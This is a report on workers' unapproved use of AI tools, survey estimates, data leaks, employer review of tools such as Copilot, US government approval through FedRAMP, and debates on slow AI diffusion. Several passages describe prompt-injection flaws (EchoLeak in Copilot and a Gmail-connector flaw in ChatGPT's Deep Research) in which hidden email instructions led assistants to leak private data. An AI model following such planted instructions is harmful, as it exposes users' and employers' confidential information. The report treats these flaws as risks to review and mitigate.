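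The ban is an imperfect guide to what happens when an employer withdraws a tool. GitHub Copilot, a separate AI assistant for programmers, stayed available throughout. The ban was also easy to evade with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky found tentative signs that VPN use in Italy rose quickly, and *Beyond Code* limits its main test of the ban's immediate effect to the first week, on the expectation that more people would get around the ban over time.

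## How much AI use happens without approval?

Depending on the survey, between 12% and about two-thirds of Germans who use AI at work do so outside official channels. The estimates differ mainly because the surveys ask different questions, and few ask whether the employer has approved the tool. Few people appear to break an outright ban on AI. Many people whose employer hasn't introduced an AI tool use one anyway, but they use it less often.

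### Not introduced, not approved or forbidden

Suppose the claims analyst at the hypothetical insurer drafts an email with a free ChatGPT account. If the insurer has never mentioned AI, the analyst is using a tool the employer has not introduced. If staff must request a review of new tools and the analyst didn't wait for one, the use is unapproved. If the insurer's policy bans ChatGPT, the use is forbidden. An employer can also approve a tool without supplying it, as the University of Waterloo does when it lets staff use personal ChatGPT accounts with public data.

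The highest estimate comes from *Low Barriers, High Stakes*, in which Arntz, Baum and colleagues (2026) surveyed German employees. Only about a third of AI users said their employer had introduced the AI tool that mattered most in their work. The researchers call the rest informal users, though their employers did not necessarily object.

*Schatten-KI* (Engels and Hammermann, 2026) reports a much lower figure. In a survey of 5,000 employees in March and April 2026, 29.1% of those who used AI for work used tools that their employer had not provided. *IW-Studie* (2026), by the news agency dts, made this sound more serious by changing "not provided" to "not authorised" and applying the figure to all employees, almost one in three of whom it said used unauthorised AI. If about half of employees use AI at work, about 14% of all employees use tools that their employer has not provided.

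Other surveys ask workers whether their employer knows they use AI. In April 2026, the German digital industry association Bitkom (2026) surveyed 550 workers, of whom 48% used AI at work. *Schatten-KI im Büro* (Pukhovich, 2026) reports that 12% of these users said their employer didn't know. That is only about 32 people, so random error alone could move the figure by 4 points either way.

The IT consultancy Tieto found more secret use. Tieto Germany's *Schatten-KI in Deutschland* (2026) reports that 20% of more than 750 workers used AI secretly in their jobs. Since 40% didn't use AI at all, this is a third of users. In Austria, 17% of workers used it secretly, according to medianet's *Schattendasein* (2026), which doesn't give the sample size. Tieto advises companies on technology, so it may gain business if employers worry about secret use.

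None of these surveys counted people who broke a ban, but the Danish survey by Humlum and Vestergaard allows a rough estimate for 2024. About 6% of workers in the 11 occupations it covered were under an explicit ban, and about 16% of those had used a chatbot for work, which comes to about 1% of all the workers. Some of these people may have used it before the ban began. The estimate also leaves out people who broke a narrower rule, for instance by pasting customer data into a permitted tool, and there may be many more who did that.

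| What the survey measured | Source | Share of AI users | Share of all workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer did not introduce the main AI tool | Arntz and colleagues | About 67% | About 43% |
| Worker uses a tool the employer did not provide | Engels and Hammermann | 29% | About 14% |
| Worker uses AI secretly | Tieto Germany | About 33% | 20% |
| Employer does not know about the use | Bitkom | 12% | About 6% |
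| Worker has used a chatbot despite a ban | Humlum and Vestergaard | 1–2% | About 1% |

The difference between the top two rows may partly reflect a real change, because Arntz and colleagues collected their data in 2024. Bitkom's *Erstmals nutzt die Mehrheit der Unternehmen KI* (2026) found that 57% of German firms used AI, almost three times as many as two years earlier. But Arntz and colleagues also defined AI broadly, counting the translation service DeepL and voice assistants such as Alexa, and few employers would formally launch those tools.

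Much of this use is probably neither approved nor forbidden. Pukhovich reports that in a poll for the TÜV association, which represents German testing and certification companies, 54% of employees said their workplace had no specific rules on AI and no explicit ban.

### What employers know

Interviewers for Bitkom's *Beschäftigte nutzen vermehrt Schatten-KI* (2025) phoned 604 German companies with at least 20 employees in summer 2025. They asked whether staff used generative AI for work on their own initiative, for example through personal accounts.

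| Company's answer | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, it is widespread | 4% | 8% |
| Yes, in isolated cases | 13% | 17% |
| Not certain, but we assume so | 17% | 17% |
| Not certain, but we assume not | 25% | 24% |
| Certainly not | 37% | 29% |

Bitkom's figure of four in ten companies includes those that only assume it happens. 25% of companies knew of any cases, and a company with one known user counts the same as one with hundreds. The question also covered personal accounts regardless of what the company had decided about AI, so employers may have approved some of this use.

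In Bitkom's earlier survey, 51% of companies were certain in 2023 that nobody used personal accounts. That share has fallen by 22 points in two years. Either more employees are using such accounts or managers have become more realistic about it.

Even employers that introduce AI may not buy business accounts. *KI in Unternehmen* (Engels and Scheufen, 2026) found that six in ten firms in German industry and related services used AI, but often only with free tools. The research institute of Germany's Federal Employment Agency, IAB (2026), surveyed workplaces in 2025. Of those that used generative AI, 90% used publicly available models, and only 45% had spent money on generative AI in the previous financial year. An employee can therefore have the employer's approval and still work under consumer terms, which give the employer little protection.

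### Adoption without approval, but less intensity

Arntz and colleagues sampled about 98,000 German employees and obtained 9,410 usable interviews between July and December 2024. They weighted the answers to match the workforce by age, qualifications and firm size. They found that 64% of employees used AI tools at least occasionally and 20% used them often.

Among formal users, whose employer had introduced their main tool, 45% used AI often, compared with 23% of informal users. The gap was smaller for text tools such as ChatGPT, which 27% of formal users and 18% of informal users used often. It was larger for tools that need more money or legal clearance. For example, about half of formal users used diagnostic or analytical AI at least occasionally, compared with about 30% of informal users.

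The researchers then compared similar workers in the same occupations and industries. Formal users were about 8 percentage points more likely to have had training in the past year. They also rated AI's benefits for the speed, quantity and quality of their work 0.39 to 0.48 points higher on a scale from 0 to 4. However, they were also 3 to 7 percentage points more likely to have AI assign their tasks, set their hours or evaluate their performance, although few workers reported any of these.

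Firms that introduce AI may be better run, so Arntz and colleagues also compared employees within the same workplace. The differences in training and supervision disappeared, but formal users still used AI more and rated its benefits higher. This comparison can't rule out that employers give tools to the people with the most use for them, and the researchers make no causal claim. IAB's *Künstliche Intelligenz wird produktiver eingeschätzt, wenn sie in Betriebsabläufe integriert ist* (2026) also reports higher productivity ratings where employers have built AI into their operations. Mauer (2026), in *Künstliche Intelligenz am Arbeitsplatz*, finds that a large part of AI use at work is still informal.

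AI tools introduced by employers were reaching much the same kinds of people as tools workers had found for themselves. A third of people using employers' tools had a degree, as did 36% of those who had found their own, compared with 19% of people who didn't use AI.

If these differences are causal, a lack of approval limits how often employees use AI more than whether they use it at all. If informal users used AI as often as formal users do, the share of employees who use it often would rise from 20% to about 29% (45% of 64%), while the share who use it at all would stay at 64%. Such a limit on frequency is plausible for the claims analyst, who can draft a general email with a personal account but can't connect that account to the mailbox or safely paste in customers' letters.

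But the survey is weak evidence that approval has no effect on adoption. It compared the kinds of people who use AI with and without an employer's tool, not how many would use it in each case. Anyone who would use AI only with permission, and doesn't have it, appears in the data as a non-user. In the seven-country survey by Bick and colleagues, AI use was about twice as common where the employer provided a tool but did nothing else as where it did nothing at all, so providing a tool may bring in some new users. The greater use may come from fitting the tool into the work, though, rather than from permission.

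### Workers with and without a policy

*Chat First, Worry Later* (Nirschl, Glas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 224 people in Europe who used ChatGPT for work, apparently in early 2024. Of these, 103 had an employer with a policy on generative AI, and the other 121 had no policy or didn't know of one. Under the most common rules, staff had to anonymise data before entering it (reported by 47 people), leave out personal information (43) or use only documents below a certain level of confidentiality (41).

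People with a policy used ChatGPT for a wider range of tasks, though the correlation was only 0.23, so having a policy accounted for about 5% of the variation. Among people without a policy, those who worried more about privacy used ChatGPT less often and for fewer tasks. Nirschl and colleagues found no such link among people with a policy. They suggest that without rules, employees have to judge the risks themselves, and cautious employees use it less. If so, even a restrictive policy could increase use among people who would otherwise worry about what is allowed.

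The researchers go further and conclude that policies don't restrict use, but their sample can't support this because it included only ChatGPT users and so left out anyone whom a policy had stopped from using it. More than three-quarters of the participants were under 35, and a third worked in IT.

Policies did little to improve people's knowledge of how ChatGPT handles their data. Participants judged 11 statements on the subject and got 36% right on average, with "unsure" counted as wrong. Nine in ten wrongly believed that OpenAI guaranteed to anonymise their personal information. Participants with a policy did slightly better, but still averaged below 40%.

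### Why staff go around the rules

The simplest reason workers use AI without approval is that they have no approved tool. In Bitkom's 2025 survey, only 26% of companies gave staff access to generative AI. The share was 23% among companies with fewer than 100 employees and 43% among those with at least 500. AI users in smaller firms are also more likely to find their own tools. According to dts, 33.5% of them used tools their employer hadn't provided, compared with 25.5% of AI users in firms with more than 250 employees. ZEW's *Employees Use AI*, based on the same survey as the study by Arntz and colleagues, concludes that German firms are failing to keep up with what their workers want.

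Others have an approved tool but prefer a better one. An analyst who uses one of the best models at home will notice if the version at work is slower or less capable. Engels and Hammermann found that using outside tools was most common where employers help staff build AI skills, which they read as demand from people who have learned what AI can do. Rates were also above average among AI users who were managers (34.6%) or under 30 (38.4%). These figures don't show whether people used outside tools because the approved one was worse or because there wasn't one.

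Slow reviews also tempt people to use tools without approval. If a review takes 17 weeks, an analyst can open a free account in a few minutes instead. There seem to be no figures on how many people use a tool while its review is pending.

In Tieto's Austrian survey, 19% of employers knowingly accepted the risk of unapproved AI use, and only 46% used technical measures to check for it.

### Does supplying a good tool reduce unapproved use?

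Many experts advise employers to supply a good tool so that staff don't look for their own. Högemann, Hauff and Thomas (2026) recommend licensed or in-house tools for this reason. Nirschl and colleagues warn that if employers block ChatGPT, staff will probably switch to alternatives that nobody has checked.

The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin. Large firms supply tools more often than small ones, and outside tools are less common there, as we would expect if supplying tools helped. But the difference is only 8 percentage points, and a quarter of AI users at large firms still use something their employer didn't provide. According to dts's account of the German study, regular use of approved tools is almost twice as common as regular use of unapproved ones, but people may be adding the approved tool to the one they already had.

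The Danish finding that AI use is about two-thirds lower under a ban is also evidence against the warning that bans backfire. Most people seem to comply, although those who don't may choose riskier tools.

An employer could fairly easily test how supplying AI licences affects unapproved use by assigning licences at random and comparing how often staff with and without one visit unapproved AI sites from company computers. This would miss use on personal phones, but it would be much better than the present evidence. Nobody seems to have published such a test. The Copilot trial by Dillon and colleagues comes closest, but it didn't record the use of other AI tools.

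### Data pasted in and data leaked

In the best-known case of staff entering secrets into a chatbot, engineers at Samsung's semiconductor division pasted source code and the contents of a meeting into ChatGPT in spring 2023. The company then blocked such tools. According to South Korean press reports, the division had allowed ChatGPT a few weeks earlier, so the engineers had misused a permitted tool. There is no public evidence that a competitor saw the code.

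A more recent case did involve an unauthorised tool. In October 2025, the New South Wales Reconstruction Authority in Australia disclosed that a former contractor had uploaded a spreadsheet to ChatGPT in March. The spreadsheet had more than 12,000 rows of data on applicants to a housing programme for flood victims, including names, addresses and some health information. The authority estimated that up to 3,000 people could be affected, but had found no evidence that the data had become public.

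In both cases, OpenAI was the only outsider known to have received the data, but that can still count as a data breach. In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority described a breach in which an employee of a doctor's practice entered patients' medical details into a chatbot, against the practice's rules.

ChatGPT users' data has also reached other people. In March 2023, a bug let some users see the titles of strangers' chats and exposed some customers' names and payment details. In the summer of 2025, Google's search results included ChatGPT conversations that users had shared by link and marked as discoverable. OpenAI then withdrew the option to make chats discoverable.

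Training is a less direct route. Nirschl and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers got ChatGPT to reproduce parts of its training data, including personal details. The researchers identified that text by matching it to material from the web, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone has recovered a file an employee pasted in. Turning training off closes this route but would not have protected an employee against the bug.

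## Can approval be faster without losing the protection it gives?

Employers can probably approve AI tools faster at little extra risk if they concentrate on what they control, such as which files a tool can open. Reviewers are unlikely to find a flaw inside the tool itself, even in a long review, and nobody examines the tool while a request waits in a queue.

### What a review can catch

Suppose the insurer is reviewing Copilot for its claims analysts. The reviewer can look for shared folders that too many people can open, and restrict access to them. An administrator can also hide whole sites from Copilot in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared files. Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) recommends this setting to every organisation that pays for Copilot.

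A review can also find weak settings in connectors. IBM studied 602 organisations that had suffered data breaches. Of those with an AI-related incident, 92% lacked proper controls on access to their AI systems, according to Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*. In about one in five affected companies, the way in was a compromised API, a connected application or a badly configured cloud service (Joos, 2026, *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls*). IBM didn't study organisations without a breach, where missing controls may be almost as common, so the 92% doesn't show how much they contributed to the incidents.

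Flaws in the tool are much harder to find. In January 2025, the security firm Aim found one in Copilot and named it EchoLeak. An outsider could email hidden instructions to an employee. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it could leak information from their files and messages without them clicking on anything. Reddy and Gujral (2025) report in *EchoLeak* that Aim told Microsoft privately, Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, and both made it public in June. Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer. It rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

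A customer's review would almost certainly have missed EchoLeak. The attack had to get past several of Microsoft's defences in turn, and the software runs only on Microsoft's servers, where customers can't inspect it. Aim's researchers found the flaw from outside, so a customer with similar specialists might have found it too, but few insurers with 1,000 staff employ any. An ordinary review could still have limited the damage if it led the insurer to restrict employees' access to data, because Copilot could leak only what the employee had permission to open.

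A long review would have helped only if it happened to be well timed. If the insurer had started its 17-week review in January 2025, it would have finished in May, at about the time of the fix. If it had started in September 2024, its analysts would have been using Copilot for months before the flaw was fixed.

Customers could have found a simpler flaw themselves. Microsoft lets customers label emails as confidential and set a rule that stops Copilot from using those emails. In January 2026, customers noticed that Copilot Chat was ignoring the rule for emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Microsoft blamed a code error and was rolling out a fix by 10 February. The insurer could have tested for this just by sending a labelled email and asking Copilot about it, as Office 365 IT Pros did after the fix. But Microsoft hasn't said whether the error had always existed or came with an update.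 If an update introduced it, a test before approval would have missed it, so the insurer would have to repeat the test regularly.

Reviewers can find other gaps by reading the product's documentation. According to Microsoft's documentation, quoted in Briefly's *Copilot Chat bug bypasses DLP on 'Confidential' email*, a label can keep a file from Copilot in some Office programs but leave it available to Copilot in Teams and to Copilot Chat.

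### What a four-month delay costs

Suppose 300 more of the insurer's staff would each save 10 hours a month with Copilot, and an hour of their time costs $60. If the review takes four months, then

*cost of delay = 300 users × 10 hours × $60 × 4 months = $720,000*

For a leak that would cost $10 million, the review pays for itself only if it cuts the chance of the leak by more than 7.2 percentage points ($720,000 ÷ $10 million).

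All five inputs are assumptions. The 10 hours are close to what AI users report. US users estimated that they saved 2.2 hours a week, or about 9.5 a month, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Generative AI, Productivity and the Future of Work*. Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study* (2026) reports about three hours a week, or 13 a month, from a European Central Bank survey. But Danish users estimated a saving of 2.8% of working time, or 4.5 hours a month. The useful saving could also be only 2 of the 10 hours, for instance if staff turn just a fifth of the time they save into other work.

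| Useful hours saved per user per month | Cost of a four-month delay | Cut in the chance of a $10 million loss that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $720,000 | 7.2 points |
| 4.5 | $324,000 | 3.2 points |
| 2 | $144,000 | 1.4 points |

The insurer would also save $36,000 by not paying for 300 seats at $30 a month during the review, which lowers each threshold by about 0.4 points.

A review of one tool could not plausibly achieve a 7.2-point cut in a year. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) puts a typical financial firm's chance of a significant security incident, from any cause, at 6.8% a year. Among firms with revenue between $100 million and $1 billion, a range that probably includes the insurer, the median loss was $467,000, and only 5% of incidents cost more than $12.3 million. These figures suggest that the insurer's chance of losing $10 million or more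 in a year is around 0.4%.

Smaller losses count too. IBM's average for a breach at a financial firm was $6.29 million, and 6.8% of that gives an expected loss of about $428,000 a year. Even if the review prevented every incident at the insurer for a year, it would save less than the $720,000 it cost. If useful savings were a fifth as large, the review would have to prevent about a third of the expected loss to cover its cost in one year, or about a ninth each year if its protection lasted for three. That is still a lot for one tool, but it is much more plausible.

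IBM's average is probably too high for a firm of this size. NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025) found that only 0.7% of insurance claims from firms with revenue below $2 billion reached $5 million. But Cyentia counts only incidents that became public, and most of these happened before firms connected AI assistants to their files. The calculation also leaves out harm to customers, who may suffer from a leak of their medical reports even if the insurer pays nothing.

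These figures give little reason to skip review, but they are a good reason to ask what each month of it adds. At the higher estimate of savings, a month's delay costs the insurer $180,000. If a request spends two of its four months in a queue, the insurer loses $360,000 and learns nothing about the tool while it waits. At $60 an hour, the same money would pay three more reviewers for a year.

### Five ways to shorten a review

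One option is to sort requests by risk and type of data. Purdue clears low-risk requests in five business days, while riskier ones wait for a monthly committee. Suppose 200 of the insurer's 300 staff handle only routine letters and get Copilot after one month, while the 100 who handle medical reports wait the full four. The cost of delay falls by half, to $360,000. But work doesn't always stay in its category. A letter about a burst pipe may mention that the customer slipped and broke a hip, and the analyst would have to notice the injury before pasting the letter into Copilot.

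An employer can also use AI that a supplier adds to software already under contract. Microsoft began adding Copilot Chat to Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook and OneNote for paying business customers in September 2025, according to *Microsoft says bug causes Copilot to summarize confidential emails*. Staff can then get access with almost no delay, because the employer already has a contract and accounts for them. But nobody has to check the settings first, and an administrator has to create the rule that keeps confidential emails from Copilot.

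New models can also arrive through tools that are already approved. Kelley (2026) reports in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that US agencies got OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models through a version of ChatGPT Enterprise that the government had already authorised. Weeks earlier, one of those models had been involved in an autonomous digital attack. An agency might reasonably have wanted to know more about the attack before its staff received the model.

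Buying a model through an existing cloud provider saves some of the work on contracts and security. It also let companies on Amazon's or Google's cloud run Claude in Europe long before Copilot customers could. But those companies had to build their own chat tools, which may take longer than a review. They also had to check whether the cloud contract covered everything that happened to their data, including any review of prompts by the model's developer.

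A zero data retention agreement removes several questions about storage and deletion. Customers with such an agreement were exempt from the court order that made OpenAI keep deleted chats. There seem to be no figures on how much review time it saves. If it halved the insurer's three-week privacy assessment, the total would fall only from 17 weeks to about 15 and a half. Requiring zero retention also rules out some of the best models, since Anthropic requires data from Claude Fable 5 to be kept. It would not have stopped an attack like EchoLeak, which leaks data while the assistant is answering.

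Finally, an employer can run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own machines. The US government has an agreement with Meta that gives agencies access to its open models, according to Briefly's *OneGov deals helping expand agencies' AI adoption, GSA official says*. If the insurer ran a model itself, no outside AI company would receive the data, so it could skip the transfer assessment and most of the four weeks its lawyers spend on the provider's terms. But it would need suitable computers and people to run them, and it couldn't choose Claude, which Anthropic doesn't release for download.

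Running a model in-house doesn't necessarily make it safer. Cybersecurity Dive reports that in IBM's study, organisations' own systems suffered more breaches than any type of cloud. This may be partly because of how much data they keep there. Joos adds that whether a company used an open or a proprietary model made almost no difference to AI-related incidents.

### Central approval in the US government

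When many organisations need the same tool, one body can do most of the review for all of them. FedRAMP, which authorises cloud services for US agencies, announced its faster 20x route in March 2025. Providers have to show measurable results, partly through automated checks, instead of describing their security controls at length. According to Continuum GRC's *Navigating FedRAMP’s Move to Certification Classes* (2026), they also no longer need a sponsoring agency, except for Class D, which covers the most sensitive data.

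In August 2025, FedRAMP began fast-tracking AI chat services for federal workers. To qualify, a provider had to show demand from at least five large agencies or a recommendation from the government's council of chief information officers, and be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months. FedRAMP (2025) listed ChatGPT Enterprise first and expected it to complete the lowest level by early November. According to OpenAI (2026), ChatGPT Enterprise reached the moderate level on 27 April 2026, eight months after it joined the fast track but 32 months after its commercial release.

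FedRAMP initially authorised 12 of 26 submissions in the first pilot and 8 of 14 in the second, with more to follow. These rates suggest that the faster route still involves real checks, but they don't show whether it finds as many problems as the old one.

The regular version of 20x has only just started. The first certification came more than 17 months after the announcement, as Will (2026) reports in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*. Will gives these totals for early November 2026:

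| Class | Nearest old level | Full certifications | Pilot certifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None (new entry level) | 7 | – |
| B | Low | 0 | 12, including Google's Gemini for Government |
| C | Moderate | 1 (Perplexity) | About 14, including ChatGPT |
| D | High | 0 | – |

Nearly 100 more products had begun the process, including one from Anthropic.

Even after a service is certified, each agency decides whether to authorise it for its own use. The certified version may also lack features of the commercial one, though OpenAI says it is narrowing this gap. If the central reviewers miss a flaw, every agency that relied on them may be exposed to it.

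Through OneGov, the General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates prices with suppliers as if the whole government were one customer, much as FedRAMP centralizes security review. Its first AI agreements cost agencies $1 or less each. By May 2026, agencies had placed more than 120 orders, which made AI tools available to about 3.4 million people, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026). Not everyone with access uses the tools, and OpenAI counted just over 1 million users across federal, state and local government.

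The low prices didn't last for every product. GSA announced that, under an agreement that took effect in October 2026, agencies pay for ChatGPT by use, at half the normal token price with no minimum. GSA's *Buy SI* lists a 40% discount on tokens for Claude Enterprise until January 2029, even though President Trump told agencies in February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's technology. Google's Gemini still costs $0.47 per agency until February 2027.

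Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement law at George Washington University, argues that such offers weaken the government's position at renewal. By then, employees have built their work around a tool, and switching is disruptive even if the data is easy to transfer. She advised agencies to settle later terms while they could still walk away. The discounts that followed suggest that GSA kept some bargaining power, but these will also end, and by then agencies will depend on the tools even more.

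### Bundling and competition

A review favours established suppliers because they have already been through one. When Microsoft adds an assistant to its office software, the insurer already has a contract, security documents and company sign-on for it. A rival would have to go through the full 17-week process. Its tool might be better, but a manager with a backlog of letters may settle for the one that is available today. After a few months, the staff have learned to use Microsoft's assistant, and the rival also has to persuade them to switch.

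The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) is looking at this kind of advantage. On 16 October 2026, it proposed giving Microsoft's business software "strategic market status", which would let the CMA set rules on bundles, compatibility and customer choice (Salvador, 2026, *UK regulator proposes new oversight of Microsoft business software*). More than a million British businesses and public bodies use the software. The CMA is concerned that Microsoft makes it too difficult to change supplier (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator*). Any measures could cover Copilot (Claessens, 2026, *Office, Defender, Copilot… Microsoft dans le viseur du Royaume-Uni pour ses logiciels*). The CMA is still consulting and has not made a final decision.

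Bundling can also make it hard to see what the AI costs. In July, the CMA opened a separate investigation into whether Microsoft misled consumers when it added Copilot to their subscriptions and raised the price. The CMA is examining whether Microsoft obscured a cheaper plan without Copilot, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises*.

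Bundling does have security advantages, though. A built-in assistant can use the permissions and sign-on that the insurer already manages, and it may not require another company to hold the data. Forcing employers to review it as slowly as a rival's tool would be fairer to the rival but would make everyone wait. Speeding up the rival's review would be better, for example by letting employers reuse one another's security evidence, as US agencies do. Rivals would also need access to the same files and emails on similar terms.

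### Why agents need another review

Each of these shortcuts reuses an earlier decision about a supplier, a contract or a place where data may go. An agent can create a new risk even when all of those stay the same, because it can act in other systems.

Even an agent that only reads can be hard to supervise. In June 2025, researchers reported a flaw that affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. As with EchoLeak, a malicious email could make the agent send private information to an outsider. The agent ran on OpenAI's servers, so the leak might not have appeared in the employer's security logs. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August, and there is no evidence of a public campaign against users. An employer that had reviewed ChatGPT as a plain chatbot would have had no reason to consider this risk until someone turned on the Gmail connector.

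Mistakes can do more harm when an agent can change records. If a chatbot gets one summary in 200 wrong, an analyst may notice the error when reading the letter. If an agent processes 10,000 letters a month and updates the claims itself, the same error rate would mean 50 incorrect claims a month, perhaps before anyone checked them.

Agents also need their own accounts to log in to other programs. In IBM's study, only 46% of organisations secured such machine accounts in their AI systems. The insurer's reviewer would want to know which records the agent's account can change, who can switch it off and whether its permissions expire.

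No single review can settle these questions for good, because the agent and the systems it connects to keep changing. FedRAMP has started to put more weight on what providers do after approval. Its director, Pete Waterman, argues that companies that can't fix dangerous flaws quickly shouldn't sell to federal agencies, according to SC Media's *FedRAMP director warns tech companies against selling to federal agencies* (2026). Some companies object that they lack the resources to make fixes within days. A small supplier may find this harder than filling in a long approval form, but rapid fixes are the main protection against a flaw like EchoLeak, which customers can't find or repair.

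The insurer can still avoid another four-month wait by giving the agent its permissions in stages. It could start by letting the agent read letters and propose changes to claims, with an analyst confirming each one. The analysts' corrections would show how often the agent is wrong, and the insurer could then let the agent make easily reversed changes, such as updating a phone number. Payments and replies to customers could still require a person's approval.

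## Would AI spread much faster without these barriers?

Cheaper licences, clearer contracts and faster approval would let more employees use AI, but people who study or sell it disagree about how much difference this would make. Some say rules and budgets hold back tools that are already useful. Others say that firms change slowly whatever the rules, that most gains won't come until firms reorganise work, or that the models still can't do enough of an employee's job. Nobody seems to have run an experiment that separates these explanations, but existing evidence limits how much any one of them can explain.

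### Four explanations for slow diffusion

OpenAI stresses access as a way to narrow what it calls the "capability overhang", the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical users use them. Its *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) describes access as "the admission ticket" but adds that people also need "agency", meaning the ability and incentive to use AI in real work. The company's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) lists access as one of three principles for narrowing the gap and gives the free version of ChatGPT as an example.

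Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, attributes more of the delay to employers' procedures. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that start-ups adopt tools such as Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, many months before a large food company does. The large company has to put the tool through legal, security and compliance checks, set it up for everyone and explain the cost to several layers of managers. But he also said many large companies take shortcuts in their usual purchasing process because they find Claude Code so productive. If so, the length of a review depends partly on how much the employer wants the tool. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell AI, so they have an interest in blaming delays on something other than their products.

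Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think organisations would change slowly even with few rules. They set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that compares AI to electricity and the internet. According to *Lab vs. Life*, they expect AI's transformative effects to take decades. In his slides on the essay, Narayanan treats inventing a capability, building products with it and spreading those products as separate stages, so a better model doesn't automatically speed up the later ones.

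Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) keep to this position in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, which divides knowledge work into deciding what to do, doing it and delivering the result. AI speeds up the second part, but they argue that better models alone won't automate the other two, even in fields with few regulatory barriers. At the hypothetical insurer, Copilot could draft a letter refusing a claim, but someone would still have to decide whether to refuse it and answer for the decision. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, accepts that a sudden break, such as AI systems starting to improve themselves, could overturn this framework. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a non-profit organisation to study such bottlenecks in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*.

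Other researchers accept that a technology can spread quickly but expect the gains to come later. In 1990 the economic historian Paul David described how many factories switching from steam to electricity replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor, which drove the same shafts and belts. The big gains came decades later, after factories had given each machine its own motor and could arrange the machines to suit the flow of work.

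The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call a similar pattern the productivity J-curve. A firm that adopts a new technology spends money and time on training and new processes. Its accounts record the cost of these but mostly not their value, so measured productivity can fall before it rises. Suppose 50 of the insurer's 1,000 staff spend a year redesigning how it handles claims, and the number of claims it settles falls by 5%. If the new process then lets all 1,000 staff settle 10% more claims than at the start, measured productivity falls from 100 to 95 and then rises to 110.

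Patel attributes most of the delay to the models' limitations. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he calls slow diffusion "cope", an excuse for what models can't do. Employers hire people all the time, even though hiring is slow and they can't be sure whom they are getting. He argues that an AI with a person's abilities would be easier to take on, because it could read all of a company's messages in minutes and the company could copy one that had already proved itself. Employers would therefore pay trillions of dollars a year for it. Since they don't, he concludes that the models lack something important, above all the ability to learn on the job.

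In a thread quoted in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Patel also denied that large companies hold back because their managers are "too stodgy". A guest on the podcast Cheeky Pint took the opposite view. He or she argued that banks and insurers could gain a great deal even if models stopped improving, but that companies with 10,000 or 100,000 staff take time to change. In the February interview, Patel accepted that diffusion might cause "a slight slowdown". He was still hiring people to pick clips from transcripts, because models did the job only moderately well and didn't improve with feedback as an employee would.

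Patel's comparison with hiring works better for an AI that could replace an employee than for a tool that saves an employee a few hours a month. Patel also overlooks how much practice employers have at hiring. The insurer has a standard contract for new analysts and a routine for giving them access to customers' files, but it may have to create both for a new AI provider.

The past year is a rough test of Patel's view. The best agents' success rate on freelance projects rose far faster than the share of US firms using AI. But organisations that already had ChatGPT Enterprise greatly increased their use of it, so they may have responded much more strongly to better models than firms that hadn't started using AI.

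### Small firms and banks

In the US, large firms are more likely than small ones to use AI, and finance firms are more likely to use it than firms in most other sectors, despite heavy regulation. If approval were the main obstacle, we might expect small firms to lead, because few of them have a security team or a review committee.

Large firms would lead on this measure even if their employees were no keener on AI than anyone else's. If each worker has a probability *p* of using AI, independently of colleagues, the share of firms of *n* workers with at least one user is

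*share of firms = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If *p* is 5%, about 23% of firms with five workers would have a user, and so would almost every firm with 250. The formula overstates the effect because the Census question is about the firm's use, not any one employee's, but larger firms would still be more likely to report using AI.

Counting workers instead of firms avoids this problem, but the results still depend on the jobs people do. Suppose that without any rules, half of people who work mainly with documents would use AI, and a tenth of everyone else. If 80% of a bank's staff work mainly with documents, 42% of its staff would use AI. At a retailer where only 20% do, the figure would be 18%. If the bank's rules then stopped a quarter of its users, its rate would fall to 31.5%, still far above the retailer's, so comparing the two rates would not reveal the effect of the rules.

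Large and small firms also differ in resources. A 17-week review costs roughly the same whether it leads to ten licences or a thousand, so a large firm pays much less per user. A small firm may skip the review but have nobody with time to find out what the tool is good for. Management may matter as well. Poquiz and Nguyen (2026), in *Why AI is not just ‘plug and play’ for businesses*, report that better-managed British firms are more likely to adopt AI, but not robotics or specialised software. If large firms are better managed on average, that may explain some of their lead.

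These comparisons therefore can't show how much more a regulated sector would use AI without its rules. A fairer test would compare people in the same occupation at similar employers with different rules, such as accountants at banks and at manufacturers of the same size.

Workers also sometimes use AI when their firm hasn't adopted it, and sometimes don't use it when their firm has. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of US firms last winter, but only 18% of firms used it in a business function, so at least 5% of firms had workers using AI without using it in a business function. Other firms used AI in a business function, but their workers didn't use it for their tasks.

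### Reasons that non-users give

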